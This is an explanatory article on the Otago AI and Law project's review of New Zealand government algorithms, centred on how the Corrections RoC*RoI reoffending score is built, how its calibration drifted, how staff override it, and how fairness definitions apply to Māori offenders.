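# The Otago AI and Law Project on Risk Scoring in New Zealand Criminal Justice and Immigration

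## The project and how it examined government algorithms

The Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project (the Otago project) was based at the University of Otago in Dunedin. Between 2017 and 2019, its lawyers, philosophers and computer scientist studied how New Zealand government agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people. An algorithm here is a set procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, category or recommendation. For more than two decades, the Department of Corrections has calculated a reoffending score, RoC*RoI, for the offenders it manages. Police officers use a checkbox form called YORST to screen young offenders. Until 2018, Immigration New Zealand used scores to decide which visa overstayers to pursue first.

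In May 2019, the team published its main findings on government algorithms in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues; "the 2019 report"). The team asked which of these algorithms need special oversight, what can go wrong with them and who should check them.

### People, funding and phases

The New Zealand Law Foundation, an independent charitable trust, paid for the work. Its *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017) announced a three-year study and a grant of NZ$400,000 from a NZ$2 million fund for research on law and information technology. By the time of its *New Research finds Government AI use needs Guidelines and Regulator* (2019), the grant had risen to as much as NZ$432,217.

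Colin Gavaghan, a law professor, led the project with Alistair Knott, a computer scientist, and James Maclaurin, a philosopher. John Zerilli, also a philosopher, and Joy Liddicoat, a research fellow, wrote the 2019 report with them. The project's University of Otago website, *Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand*, also lists a role for Knott at the technology company Soul Machines and one for Liddicoat as vice president of InternetNZ, which manages the country's internet domain.

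The original plan was broad and included the ethics of driverless cars, but the team later settled on two phases. Phase 1 dealt with prediction in government. Gavaghan and colleagues thought regulating companies such as Google and Facebook was at least as urgent, but that would depend on slow international negotiation, whereas a government can change the conduct of its own departments fairly quickly. The companies also build their models with much the same techniques, so the team expected lessons from government to apply to them too. Phase 2 dealt with employment. It included the University of Otago's *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2019) and ended in May 2021 with a report on jobs and work, which made 25 recommendations according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Publications & Resources*.

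Much of the groundwork for Phase 1 took place at a roundtable on AI in criminal justice, held in Dunedin on 11 and 12 December 2017. The programme, the University of Otago's *Roundtable on Uses of Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (2017), lists talks by the psychologist Maaike Helmus on the accuracy of risk assessment tools, Sam Corbett-Davies of Stanford University on fair design, and Len Cook, a former Government Statistician, on the standards New Zealand should apply. The team had held a sister meeting in Oxford that November, and UnBias, a British research project on algorithmic bias, took part. UnBias' *Roundtable on Uses of Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (2018) lists the organisers' five topics: accuracy, bias, control, transparency, and oversight and regulation.

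Gavaghan and colleagues use the term "case studies" only for overseas systems, none of which was in use in New Zealand when they wrote. PredPol, an American product, forecasts where and when crimes will occur from the type, place and time of past crimes. HART, which police in Durham, England, were testing, sorts people under arrest into risk bands. COMPAS is a commercial reoffending score that some American courts consult. The team chose these systems because they had caused the most controversy, and acknowledged that they might not be typical. Of the New Zealand tools, YORST appears in the discussion of definitions and RoC*RoI in the survey of current uses, and appendices give the contents of both. The team also commented in a 2019 law journal article, an online article of April 2018 and several press statements.

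### Why the team chose "predictive models"

A law has to make clear to courts and agencies which systems it covers, and the team thought the term "artificial intelligence" did this poorly. In 2018 the AI Forum of New Zealand, a national association for the field, had defined AI as advanced digital technology that lets machines match or surpass abilities that would require intelligence in a person. Gavaghan and colleagues asked what counts as "advanced". Few people could explain how a pocket calculator works, yet hardly anyone wants AI rules to cover calculators. The team also cited the legal scholar Roger Brownsword on a dilemma in regulating any new technology. Detailed rules soon stop fitting the technology, but loose rules leave people unsure what the law requires.

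The project focused on predictive models, which are tools derived from past cases that estimate an unknown outcome from known facts. The outcome may already exist. For example, a tool that estimates whether a patient has a disease is a predictive model, because the doctor cannot observe the disease directly.

The past cases form the training set, which records both the input facts and the outcome for each case. The team gives the example of a list of people's heights and weights. An analyst plots each person as a point, finds the line closest to the points overall, and uses it to estimate a person's weight from their height alone. This technique, called linear regression, dates from the early nineteenth century.

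For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a reconviction, analysts commonly use logistic regression. They multiply each input by a weight, then add the results and a constant to get a total *z*. They convert this total into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a total of 2 gives about 88 percent, and a total of −2 gives about 12 percent. A computer uses the training set to find the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. RoC*RoI uses logistic regression, as does the system that the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public injury insurer, introduced in 2018 to approve simple claims automatically. ACC said it chose the method because it was transparent and easy to adjust.

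The definition covers the mortality tables of eighteenth-century life insurers as well as modern neural networks, and the team regarded this breadth as an advantage. A regulator can ask how often a model is wrong, whom it is wrong about and whether anyone can explain its output, regardless of the technique it uses. An agency could not avoid these questions by calling its tool statistics instead of AI.

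Government agencies also use ranking systems and business rules, which are not predictive models. A ranking system orders people by a weighted sum of attributes. A hospital, for example, might rank patients for surgery by the seriousness of their condition, their age and the chance of success. The arithmetic can look just like the sum inside a logistic regression, but people usually set the weights by judgement, and no later event can show that one patient deserved a higher place than another. A business rule is simpler still. It is code that automates a routine task, such as working out weekly pay from hours and rates.

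The distinction between ranking and prediction is not always clear. Gavaghan and colleagues note that designers often choose the weights in a ranking system to reproduce human experts' rankings. The researchers also count any model trained on past human decisions as predictive, because it in effect predicts what a person would have decided. If a computer fitted a ranking system's weights to experts' past rankings, the system would therefore seem to qualify as a predictive model.

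As far as the team knew, YORST's designers had worked out its scoring by hand, so it did not meet the team's definition of a predictive model. It still raised many of the same concerns, but rules limited to predictive models would not cover it. The team therefore wanted regulators to consider the harm a tool can do as well as its design.

### Measuring a model's errors

A model can fit its training set so closely that it reproduces chance patterns in that group's records, which statisticians call overfitting. Analysts therefore have to test it on people whose records were not used to build it. Gavaghan and colleagues add that agencies should repeat the test regularly because populations change.

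A model that sorts people into two classes can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. The team explained this with a fraud detection tool. In the invented figures below, the tool assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 commit fraud.

| | Committed fraud | Did not commit fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
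| Flagged by the tool | 70 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 820 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 890 people correctly, or 89 percent. A tool that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly, so the percentage of correct answers alone is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. It is more useful to know that this tool catches 70 percent of the fraudsters (its true positive rate) and flags about 9 percent of honest people (its false positive rate), and that more than half of the people it flags are honest.

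Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which staff will act on it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more honest people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen fraudster scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person. Drawing straight lines from the single threshold in the table to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph gives an AUC of about 0.81. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show which threshold an agency has chosen, and a model with a good overall AUC can have a worse one for a particular group.

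Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on how an algorithm is used. Gavaghan and colleagues would accept more false positives in choosing people for a rehabilitation project, and more false negatives in deciding guilt. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist who had worked on HART and spoke at the Dunedin roundtable, told the Otago Daily Times that its designers had made it err on the side of caution so that police could trust a low-risk label. This meant intensive treatment for some people who did not need it. Early results suggested a success rate of 98 percent in picking low-risk offenders and 88 percent in picking high-risk ones. Those percentages do not measure how many low-risk people HART placed in a higher band.

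### The government's stocktake and the team's reply

In April 2018, Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli wrote in *Where did it algo wrong?* that they did not know how many predictive systems government agencies were using, and doubted that anyone did. On 14 May, in Stats NZ's briefing *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018), officials confirmed to ministers that no central record of these systems existed and proposed to compile one.

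Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions in June and July 2018, and the government released the results that October as Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018). The Otago team counted 32 algorithms in it. The report focused on "operational algorithms", which produce or materially inform decisions that significantly affect individuals or groups. This category is wider than the team's because it includes ranking systems, but it excludes business rules and tools for policy research.

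Stats NZ's report was reassuring in tone. Its executive summary described all the algorithms as "embedded in policies that deliver clear public benefit", though the body more carefully described the policies as "intended to deliver some level of public benefit". Stats NZ also wrote that humans review and make almost all significant decisions, and that no agency had described a computer making a significant decision against a person without human oversight. It did mention that Inland Revenue may automatically deduct debts such as child support from a person's wages or bank account, after giving the person a chance to settle.

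All of this rested on what the agencies reported about themselves. Few reported any regular process for reviewing algorithms already in use, and only a minority described a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development. The list of algorithms was also incomplete. Corrections reported a single operational algorithm, RoC*RoI, but Gavaghan and colleagues pointed to others in the prison and probation system, including an automated scale for the risk of sexual reoffending.

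The team welcomed the stocktake but also criticised it. In a University of Otago (2018) statement of 26 October, Maclaurin said that a list is very different from an audit. He found almost nothing about how accurate the algorithms were or what sorts of errors they made, and no discussion of whether the errors affected groups differently. The entry for RoC*RoI supports his criticism. It lists the score's inputs and uses, and cites research that simple risk scales outperform professional judgement, but gives no figure for RoC*RoI's own accuracy. Maclaurin also asked whether an agency should use a tool that leaves the average person better off but a few unusual people much worse off.

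The researchers also complained that Stats NZ had asked agencies to describe in general how their systems work, whereas a person who wants to appeal needs to know how a system reached a particular decision. *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, published by Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues in the *New Zealand Law Journal* in February 2019, argued that releasing computer code would let experts check a tool but would do little to explain a decision to the person it affects. The paper also pointed out that Stats NZ had barely referred to law, although the Official Information Act already entitles people to reasons for official decisions about them.

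Stats NZ had suggested a centre of excellence to advise agencies. Knott liked the idea but wanted the centre to evaluate every system as well, with four standard questions:

- How accurate are its decisions?
- Is there evidence of bias in relation to particular social groups?
- Can it give explanations of its decisions?
- If staff use it to inform their own decisions, has anyone trained them to do so?

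The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency AI survey* (2026) found 545 uses of AI at 59 organisations, up from 272 at 70 organisations in the previous survey. These totals cannot be compared with the 2018 count of 32, because the newer surveys count uses of AI, a category the Otago team had found too vague.

### The five concerns

The 2019 report includes Knott's questions in a list of five concerns: accuracy, human control, transparency, bias and privacy. Gavaghan and colleagues wanted independent, public checks of accuracy. As an example of what can happen without them, Liddicoat and colleagues had described a risk assessment system that courts in Washington, DC, used for young offenders from 2004. When defence lawyers finally looked into it in 2018, they found only two studies of its validity, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis.

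The team worried about human control because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" could then become what they called a regulatory placebo, comforting but useless. It could even do harm if a person overrides a more accurate tool. The law also generally bars officials from handing a decision Parliament has given them to someone or something else, and an official who follows a score without thinking comes close to doing so.

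To make government models transparent, the team wanted them open to public inspection, and wanted complex ones supplemented with a second system that produces explanations a layperson can follow. Maclaurin thought New Zealand was better placed to achieve this than some countries because its agencies had tended to build their own tools and so knew how they worked. Bias is harder to deal with. Removing ethnicity from a model's inputs does not guarantee fair results, since other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. Fairness also has several definitions, and a model may be unable to satisfy them all at once.

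The 2019 report gave regulation, one of the five topics in Oxford, a separate chapter, which proposed an independent regulator. The report also addressed privacy, which had not been one of the five. The team recommended that agencies state more specifically why they collect personal information. They also asked the government to consider a right to reasonable inferences, which would protect people against unreasonable conclusions that an agency draws from their data.

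## How the RoC*RoI reoffending score works and how far it can be relied on

RoC*RoI estimates the chance that a court will convict a person of a new offence and imprison them for it within five years. The five years start on the day of release for someone leaving prison, or at the start of the sentence for someone on a community sentence. Scores run from 0 to 1. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *4.7 Risk of Re-offending* explains them in terms of groups, so that of 100 people who score 0.5, about 50 should return to prison within five years.

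Johnston, who had run the research team at Corrections since 2004, gives the history of the score in *Assessing risk of re-offending* (written in February 2021). The department's psychologists developed the score in 1995 with statisticians at the University of Canterbury, using records of people convicted of imprisonable offences in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Staff began using it generally in 2001, after a pilot.

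### Two risks multiplied together

RoC*RoI stands for risk of reconviction times risk of reimprisonment. The first number is the chance that a court will convict the person again, and the second is the chance that the court will then send them to prison. Multiplying them gives the chance that both will happen. Corrections treats a score below 0.3 as low risk, from 0.3 up to 0.7 as medium, and 0.7 or more as high. The people in this table are invented.

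| Illustrative offender | Risk of reconviction | Risk of imprisonment if reconvicted | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent minor offender | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Low |
| Occasional serious offender | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Medium |
| Frequent serious offender | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | High |

A persistent minor offender is almost certain to be back in court but counts as low risk. Corrections intended this result, and officials wrote in explanatory notes to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Risk of Reconviction* (1999) that they chose the combined measure over the risk of reconviction alone to target serious reoffending. Neither of the two risks multiplied to give the score can exceed 1, so a person reaches the high band only if both are at least 0.7.

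The boundaries between the bands date from the mid-2000s, when Corrections reorganised its rehabilitation work, and are based partly on practical considerations. In February 2021 the department was considering moving to five bands, which Johnston described as international best practice.

### The facts behind the score

The formula has about 35 variables, nearly all taken from court records. They are static, meaning the person cannot change them, such as age at first conviction. An appendix by Gavaghan and colleagues lists 22 variables for the reconviction half of the score. These include the person's sex, the number and seriousness of past offences, the time between the two most recent sentences, and whether the most serious current offence is a traffic offence. Most have separate versions for men and women, so the same history can carry a different weight for each. The time a person has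 spent out of prison since turning 13 enters as a logarithm, so going from one year to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty.

Finishing a treatment course or finding a job does not lower the score. Gavaghan and colleagues observed that offenders can lower it only by committing fewer offences. They saw this as a reason to publish the details of the score, since nobody could use them to cheat.

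Corrections has been fairly open about the formula. In a 2018 Official Information Act request, *Updated information regarding ROC*ROI algorithm and Seriousness of Offence Scores*, Wilson cited a copy that the department had released in 2012 with its numerical weights. Anyone with that formula, the official table of offence seriousness and their own criminal record could check the arithmetic of their score.

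Nobody could do this with COMPAS, the American score. Its owner, then called Northpointe, treated the model as a trade secret and disclosed only the kinds of statistical technique it used. In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin, partly because he could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that Loomis could still dispute the resulting scores and that the judge had discretion over how to use them. But it required that judges receive warnings with any COMPAS score, including that the company kept its method secret and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment because populations change.

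### Cases the formula handles badly

Corrections staff reported RoC*RoI scores that did not fit what they knew about an offender, and the New Zealand Department of Corrections listed several kinds of mismatch in its notes. For example, some repeat drunk drivers scored low or medium because few drivers like them had gone to prison in the years the data came from, before courts became stricter.

Many men convicted of sexual offences against children also had very low scores. Their offences tend to be far apart and can go undetected for years, so a conviction record is a poor guide to what they have done or will do. Corrections normally classified all these men as high risk whatever their score. RoC*RoI did better with men convicted of aggressive sexual offences against adults, such as rape.

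The computer system could not use Youth Court histories or judge the seriousness of overseas convictions, so a young adult or a recent arrival with a long record could look like a first offender.

The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Policies, guidelines and current practices* mentions a suggestion that factors specific to women would make the RoC*RoI score more accurate for them. It also says the score had not been shown to predict women's misconduct in prison, which matters for their security classification.

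### How accuracy declined

In the development study, which the New Zealand Department of Corrections published in 1999, Bakker, O'Malley and Riley built their models on one set of records and tested them on others, including some from a different period. They found that the models were accurate and that the link between criminal history and reconviction was stable over time.

A 2004 check found very high correlations between scores and actual rates of reconviction and imprisonment. But a high correlation does not by itself show that the scores match the actual rates. If groups scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 went to prison at rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the correlation would be perfect even though every score was twice the true rate.

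Something like this later happened to people on community sentences. RoC*RoI predicted that 45 percent of those scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 would go to prison within five years. Johnston reported that only about half that many did. That rate, 22 or 23 percent, would have put them in the low band instead of the medium one. The errors were largest in the middle of the scale and for certain crimes, such as burglary and driving offences.

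For released prisoners, the score remained accurate into the late 2010s. A score of 0.45 therefore indicated a different risk for a person leaving prison than for a person starting a community sentence. The score had lost its calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same actual rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group.

The cause was largely a change in the authorities' behaviour. RoC*RoI predicts what police and courts will do as well as what offenders will do. Police pursued drunk drivers more aggressively, and a change in the law in the mid-2000s made prison more likely for them. In October 2007, new community sentences made prison less likely for moderately serious offences. Over 25 years, the share of people on community sentences who went to prison within five years fell. The rate for released prisoners stayed fairly flat and began to rise after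 2010.

Gavaghan and colleagues asked for a fixed procedure for retesting every model in use and collecting new data for it, to address this sort of drift. RoC*RoI's history supports their proposal. The New Zealand Department of Corrections had updated the model at least once before, and its *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* reports that the update let the department drop ethnicity from the formula with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the overestimate for community sentences grew until the predicted rate was double the real one. The government's 2018 stocktake gave the public no indication of this.

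### The recalibration

Corrections' statisticians then recalibrated the score, using about 40,000 people who had left prison or started a community sentence in 2011. They followed each person's record for five years. They kept the existing variables and changed only the weights, to best match who had actually gone to prison. The new version gives more weight to earlier convictions, to the seriousness of past offences and to how quickly one sentence followed another. It gives less weight to driving and drug offences.

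Academics at the University of Canterbury and an analyst at a Wellington consultancy reviewed the work. One of the reviewers, Randolph Grace, reproduced the results and concluded in 2018 that the new version would assess risk better than the old one. By February 2021 Corrections was introducing the new version across the department and rescoring everyone it managed. Staff individually reviewed any prisoner whose score would move to a different band, for example by dropping from 0.75 to 0.65.

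This gave the Otago team part of what it wanted, because people outside Corrections had checked the model, although some of them worked at the university that helped to build the original. However, the check was not public, since Grace's report is unpublished and Johnston gives no error rates or AUC for the new version. He also doesn't say whether anyone tested it on people outside the 2011 group, which is the usual safeguard against overfitting. He wrote that Corrections was preparing an article on the recalibration for a peer-reviewed journal, and that the staff involved were in contact with academics, including some at Otago's law school.

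A five-year prediction also takes at least five years to test fully. The new weights reflect court decisions from 2011 to 2016. For people Corrections scored with these weights in early 2021, the five years ended in 2026 at the earliest, so a full test of the new version in everyday use has only recently become possible.

Research on other tools suggests that static facts alone leave out useful information. DRAOR is a list of 19 items, such as drinking, housing and friends, that probation officers re-rate as a person's life changes. *Using a reassessment framework to determine critical case management needs* (2023), an Australian study, summarises earlier New Zealand research in which DRAOR's own AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.70. The best predictions in that research came from combining recent DRAOR ratings with a static score developed in New Zealand.

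*Psychometric Properties of the LS/CMI Among Men Under Correctional Supervision* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The LS/CMI is a longer assessment that covers criminal history, work, family, companions and drug use. In a sample of 772 men managed by Corrections, its accuracy over one year was only low to moderate, but it still improved on predictions from a static measure in routine use, a description that fits RoC*RoI.

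### Which decisions the score informs

Corrections uses RoC*RoI to plan sentences, choose people for rehabilitation programmes and decide how closely to supervise them in the community. The New Zealand Parole Board also considers it when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. A high score can therefore help a prisoner get into a programme but count against them at a parole hearing.

Johnston thought the overestimate for community sentences was unlikely to have caused injustice. He argued that people on these sentences face no decision comparable to parole, and that at worst someone might have had to complete a programme they did not need. That would still be a burden, and if places were scarce, it could also have kept out someone who needed the programme more.

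His argument also depended on sentencing judges not seeing the scores. If they did, a high score could lead to a harsher sentence, which would raise the next score, and so on. He said in 2021 that judges do not receive them, but the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *What Works Now?* (2009) stated that scores had "been included in pre-sentence reports provided to judges at sentencing".

Both statements could be true if the practice ended at some point. It may have ended when pre-sentence assessments changed alongside new sentencing and parole laws in 2007. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Outcome: Sentence Options are used Effectively*, a plan for 2008/09, mentions these new assessments and says judges will receive advice on the risks an offender poses. That advice might contain a score, or only a probation officer's opinion. Johnston does not mention the earlier practice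 or say when it stopped, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Even if the judge doesn't see the number, a score can influence a sentence through the officer who advises the judge. The notes on drunk drivers suggest that this happened. In them, staff were instructed to consider overriding a low or medium score when a repeat drunk driver faced possible imprisonment, which would have been unnecessary if the score could not affect the sentence.

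### Human judgement and professional override

Judges have certainly seen RoC*RoI scores in one other kind of case, that of extended supervision orders, which keep some offenders under supervision after their sentences end. In *Belcher v Chief Executive of the Department of Corrections*, reported in 2007, a man appealed against an order that rested partly on his RoC*RoI result. The Court of Appeal said that such decisions must take account of events since release. If an accident had left him tetraplegic, for example, he would presumably no longer be likely to reoffend, whatever his scores were.

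Gavaghan and colleagues linked this to the "broken leg problem", named after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows the person broke a leg this morning can make a better prediction.

Corrections deals with such cases through professional override, which lets probation officers, psychologists and case managers treat a person as higher or lower risk than the score indicates. They must give sound reasons, usually drawn from other assessments, and they use override mainly to get people into programmes. Johnston cited override, along with the Parole Board's freedom to weigh other factors, as evidence that Corrections keeps humans in charge, which is a principle of the Algorithm Charter. In February 2021 Corrections was preparing to sign the charter, a voluntary commitment by government agencies.

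The power to override the score is useful only if staff are willing to disagree with it. Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that staff would do so reliably, because people readily trust a machine that is usually right. Research on pilots, drivers and others who supervise machines shows that this "automation complacency" affects experts as much as novices, and that training does little to reduce it. People stay alert when a system often fails, so staff could check a more accurate RoC*RoI less carefully than a poor one.

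Complacency can also make a decision unlawful. Officials must not hand over a decision that Parliament has given them, and they must not "fetter" their discretion by following a fixed policy without considering the case in front of them. A Parole Board that rubber-stamped scores would risk breaking both rules, even if its members formally signed every decision. Using a score as one piece of advice is lawful, but an outsider may be unable to tell that apart from rubber-stamping.

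Gavaghan and colleagues suggested that officials could form their own view first and then use the algorithm to check it. They wanted more research on whether this works. They also thought Parliament could authorise officials to delegate a task fully to a tool, but only where the tool was clearly better than people at it.

However, there is a large body of evidence that people predict badly. Meehl is known less for the broken-leg example than for showing that simple formulas often predict better than trained experts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offered two reasons, that experts overcomplicate simple decisions and that they judge the same facts differently on different occasions. Corrections adopted RoC*RoI because of such research, which implies that an override may replace a better prediction with a worse one.

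The Otago team also cited *R v Peta*, another 2007 appeal against an extended supervision order. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal partly because someone had made a mistake when scoring the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale, a different tool from RoC*RoI, by hand. A computer should have calculated the result, and the court directed that only electronically scored results from that scale should be used as evidence in future. *Peta* is good authority for having computers calculate scores, but it offers little guidance on whether a person should make the final decision about risk.

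*Belcher* and *Peta* are therefore compatible. An override makes most sense when staff have information that the formula leaves out, such as a serious injury, a Youth Court record or an overseas conviction. It is much harder to justify when it rests only on an officer's different impression of the same criminal history.

It is unclear whether Corrections staff observe this distinction. In November 2018, Jackman asked the department in *Roc*roi override* who could override a score, who approved the change and how large it could be. Gavaghan and colleagues had found no published reply when they completed their report. Johnston later named the kinds of staff who can override a score, but gave no limit on the size of a change and no figures on how often staff make one. Corrections could compare people whom staff moved up or down with others who had the same score and see who went to prison. The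 comparison would need care because the extra treatment or supervision that follows an override may change what a person does.

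## Ethnicity, proxies and discrimination in RoC*RoI and the youth screening tool

When Corrections brought RoC*RoI into general use in 2001, ethnicity was one of its inputs. The NZ Herald reported that a person who gave their ethnicity as Māori automatically scored higher than a non-Māori person with a similar background and crime. Tom Hemopo, a probation officer in Napier, objected to the system, and his superiors warned him that he could be disciplined if he refused to attend a training course on it. In 2002 he took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates complaints that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs.

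### Removing ethnicity from the score

RoC*RoI's developers originally included ethnicity because it added a little predictive power. When they set its weight to zero as a test, accuracy fell by 2 percent, according to the New Zealand Department of Corrections. In 2003, before the Tribunal heard the claim, the department reviewed the variable again in response to concern about its "negative connotations". It found that it could set ethnicity's weight to zero with no measurable loss of accuracy if it adjusted the other weights.

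According to Gavaghan and colleagues, the department explained that ethnicity correlated highly with the other variables. Those variables were therefore acting as proxies for ethnicity after Corrections removed it. Suppose Māori offenders tend to be younger at their first conviction. If an analyst drops ethnicity and refits the model, the weight on age at first conviction can grow to make up the difference. The model predicts about as well as before, and Māori still score higher on average. The main change is that non-Māori people with an early first conviction now score higher too.

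In 2007 Corrections drew a different conclusion from the same result. It reasoned that if ethnicity added nothing to the prediction, judges must be giving similar sentences to Māori and non-Māori offenders with similar records. The result is weak evidence for this. If judges did imprison Māori more readily, variables correlated with being Māori could account for much of the effect. And even if judges were even-handed, offenders' records could reflect earlier police decisions about whom to stop and charge.

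### The Waitangi Tribunal's decision

The Tribunal heard the claim in December 2004 and released its report in October 2005. Hemopo, acting for the iwi (tribe) Ngāti Kahungunu, argued that RoC*RoI and the Māori Culture-Related Needs assessment (MaCRNs) disadvantaged Māori in the type and length of their sentences. Corrections used MaCRNs only for offenders who identified as Māori and had at least a medium risk of reoffending. One of its questions concerned an offender who thought a barman had made him wait because he was Māori. Hemopo's lawyer said the assessment treated Māori culture as inherently violent.

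The Tribunal found no evidence that RoC*RoI caused prejudice to any Māori individual or group, according to its summary in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005). It could not say the same of MaCRNs because there was no reliable way to measure their effects. It thought longer sentences were unlikely, but wanted independent experts to evaluate MaCRNs urgently. An initial investigation in June 2007, described in the Department of Corrections' *2.4 Post-sentencing processes*, concluded that MaCRNs seemed to motivate some offenders but often led to no further action.

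The Tribunal also criticised Corrections for failing to consult Māori, but accounts differ on which tool this concerned. Johnston quotes the Tribunal as calling the lack of adequate consultation on RoC*RoI "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles" in its full report. In its summary, the Tribunal mentions a breach only in the development and monitoring of MaCRNs. The Tribunal may have criticised Corrections over both tools in the full report and mentioned only the more serious case in the summary.

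Scoop's *Corrections welcomes Waitangi Tribunal decision* reports that Corrections' chief executive, Barry Matthews, said he was pleased with the finding on prejudice. But the finding does not settle the question of proxies for ethnicity. Ethnicity no longer affected the score by the time of the hearing, so Hemopo had put less emphasis on RoC*RoI. The Tribunal also had to apply the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, which concerns prejudice that has occurred or is likely to occur. It accepted that some effects of the score were still uncertain, but did not think they were likely to disadvantage Māori.

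### Three definitions of fairness

The social work scholar Emily Keddell argued in 2018 that every remaining variable, such as age at first offence or number of convictions, "will over-identify Māori as being high risk". Johnston wrote in 2021 that RoC*RoI assesses the risk of reoffending among Māori very accurately. Both claims can be true, because a score can be accurate for a group and still make more of one kind of error about its members.

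Gavaghan and colleagues set out three broad definitions of fairness, which separate these claims:

- Anti-classification means that a model uses neither protected characteristics, such as race, nor proxies for them.
- Classification parity means that a model performs equally well for each group on some common measure. One version, error-rate balance, requires equal rates of false positives or false negatives.
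- Calibration, which RoC*RoI lost for people on community sentences, means that a score indicates the same actual risk in every group.

Setting the weight on ethnicity to zero met only half of the first definition because the proxies remained. Johnston's claim is closest to calibration, and Keddell's objection can be read as a concern about error rates.

The invented figures below show how a model can satisfy one definition and fail another. Each group has 100 people. In both groups, 60 percent of the high band and 20 percent of the low band reoffend, so the bands are calibrated.

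| | Group A, high band | Group A, low band | Group B, high band | Group B, low band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 30 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Do not reoffend | 20 | 40 | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

In group A, 60 people do not reoffend, and the model put 20 of them in the high band, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In group B, it put 8 of 72 such people in the high band, or 11 percent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B. The model also misses a larger share of reoffenders in group B (16 of 28, or 57 percent) than in group A (10 of 40, or 25 percent).

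The cause is the difference in the groups' overall rates of reoffending, which are 40 and 28 percent. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high band that reoffends, and *t* the share of its reoffenders in the high band. Then:

false positive rate = *t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If two groups have different overall reoffending rates, but the same proportion of people in the high band reoffend in each group, the band cannot include both the same proportion of each group's reoffenders and the same proportion of each group's non-reoffenders (the false positive rate). The only exceptions are when everyone in the band reoffends or no one does.

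An agency could equalise the false positive rates by moving two-thirds of group A's high band, chosen at random, into the low band. But a low-risk rating would then mean a 36 percent chance of reoffending in group A, compared with 20 percent in group B, and three-quarters of group A's reoffenders would be rated low risk.

### COMPAS and the evidence on RoC*RoI

This conflict was central to an American dispute over COMPAS in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained in the *Washington Post* that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42 percent of black defendants medium or high risk, but only 22 percent of white defendants. Yet among all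 defendants who scored seven, 61 percent of black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe, COMPAS's owner, defended the score by citing this kind of equality and accused ProPublica of statistical errors, but ProPublica stood by its conclusion.

Reoffending rates also differ by ethnicity in New Zealand. The Department of Corrections' *Reducing Inequalities* gives reconviction rates of 45.6 percent for Māori and 37.7 percent for Europeans, and reimprisonment rates of 14.2 percent for Māori and 10.1 percent for Europeans. If RoC*RoI is calibrated across these groups, its error rates will almost certainly differ between them too. Johnston does not report error rates by ethnicity, so his article does not show how large the difference is.

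A higher false positive rate would hurt Māori at parole hearings. For places on rehabilitation programmes, a false negative may be worse, so the same score could disadvantage different groups in different decisions.

Calibration also has limits as a test of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, whom Gavaghan and colleagues quote, describe a bank that bases its risk estimates on applicants' neighbourhoods and ignores their incomes and credit histories. The estimates could be calibrated for every ethnic group, but the bank would still turn away creditworthy people from poor areas. RoC*RoI uses far more individual information, but its inputs are static, so it too can group together people with quite different prospects.

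Because RoC*RoI predicts convictions and imprisonment, even a calibrated score can reproduce differences in how the authorities treat each group. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit another serious offence, but the authorities catch and imprison 60 percent of the offenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. Calibrated scores would then average 0.3 and 0.2. They would predict imprisonment accurately but make one group look more likely to reoffend, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

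Johnston recognised that racial profiling by police can raise a minority group's conviction rates and therefore its risk scores, and noted that New Zealand Police had recently acknowledged bias in frontline work. He was mainly concerned about scores that influence sentencing, but the same problem could affect parole decisions.

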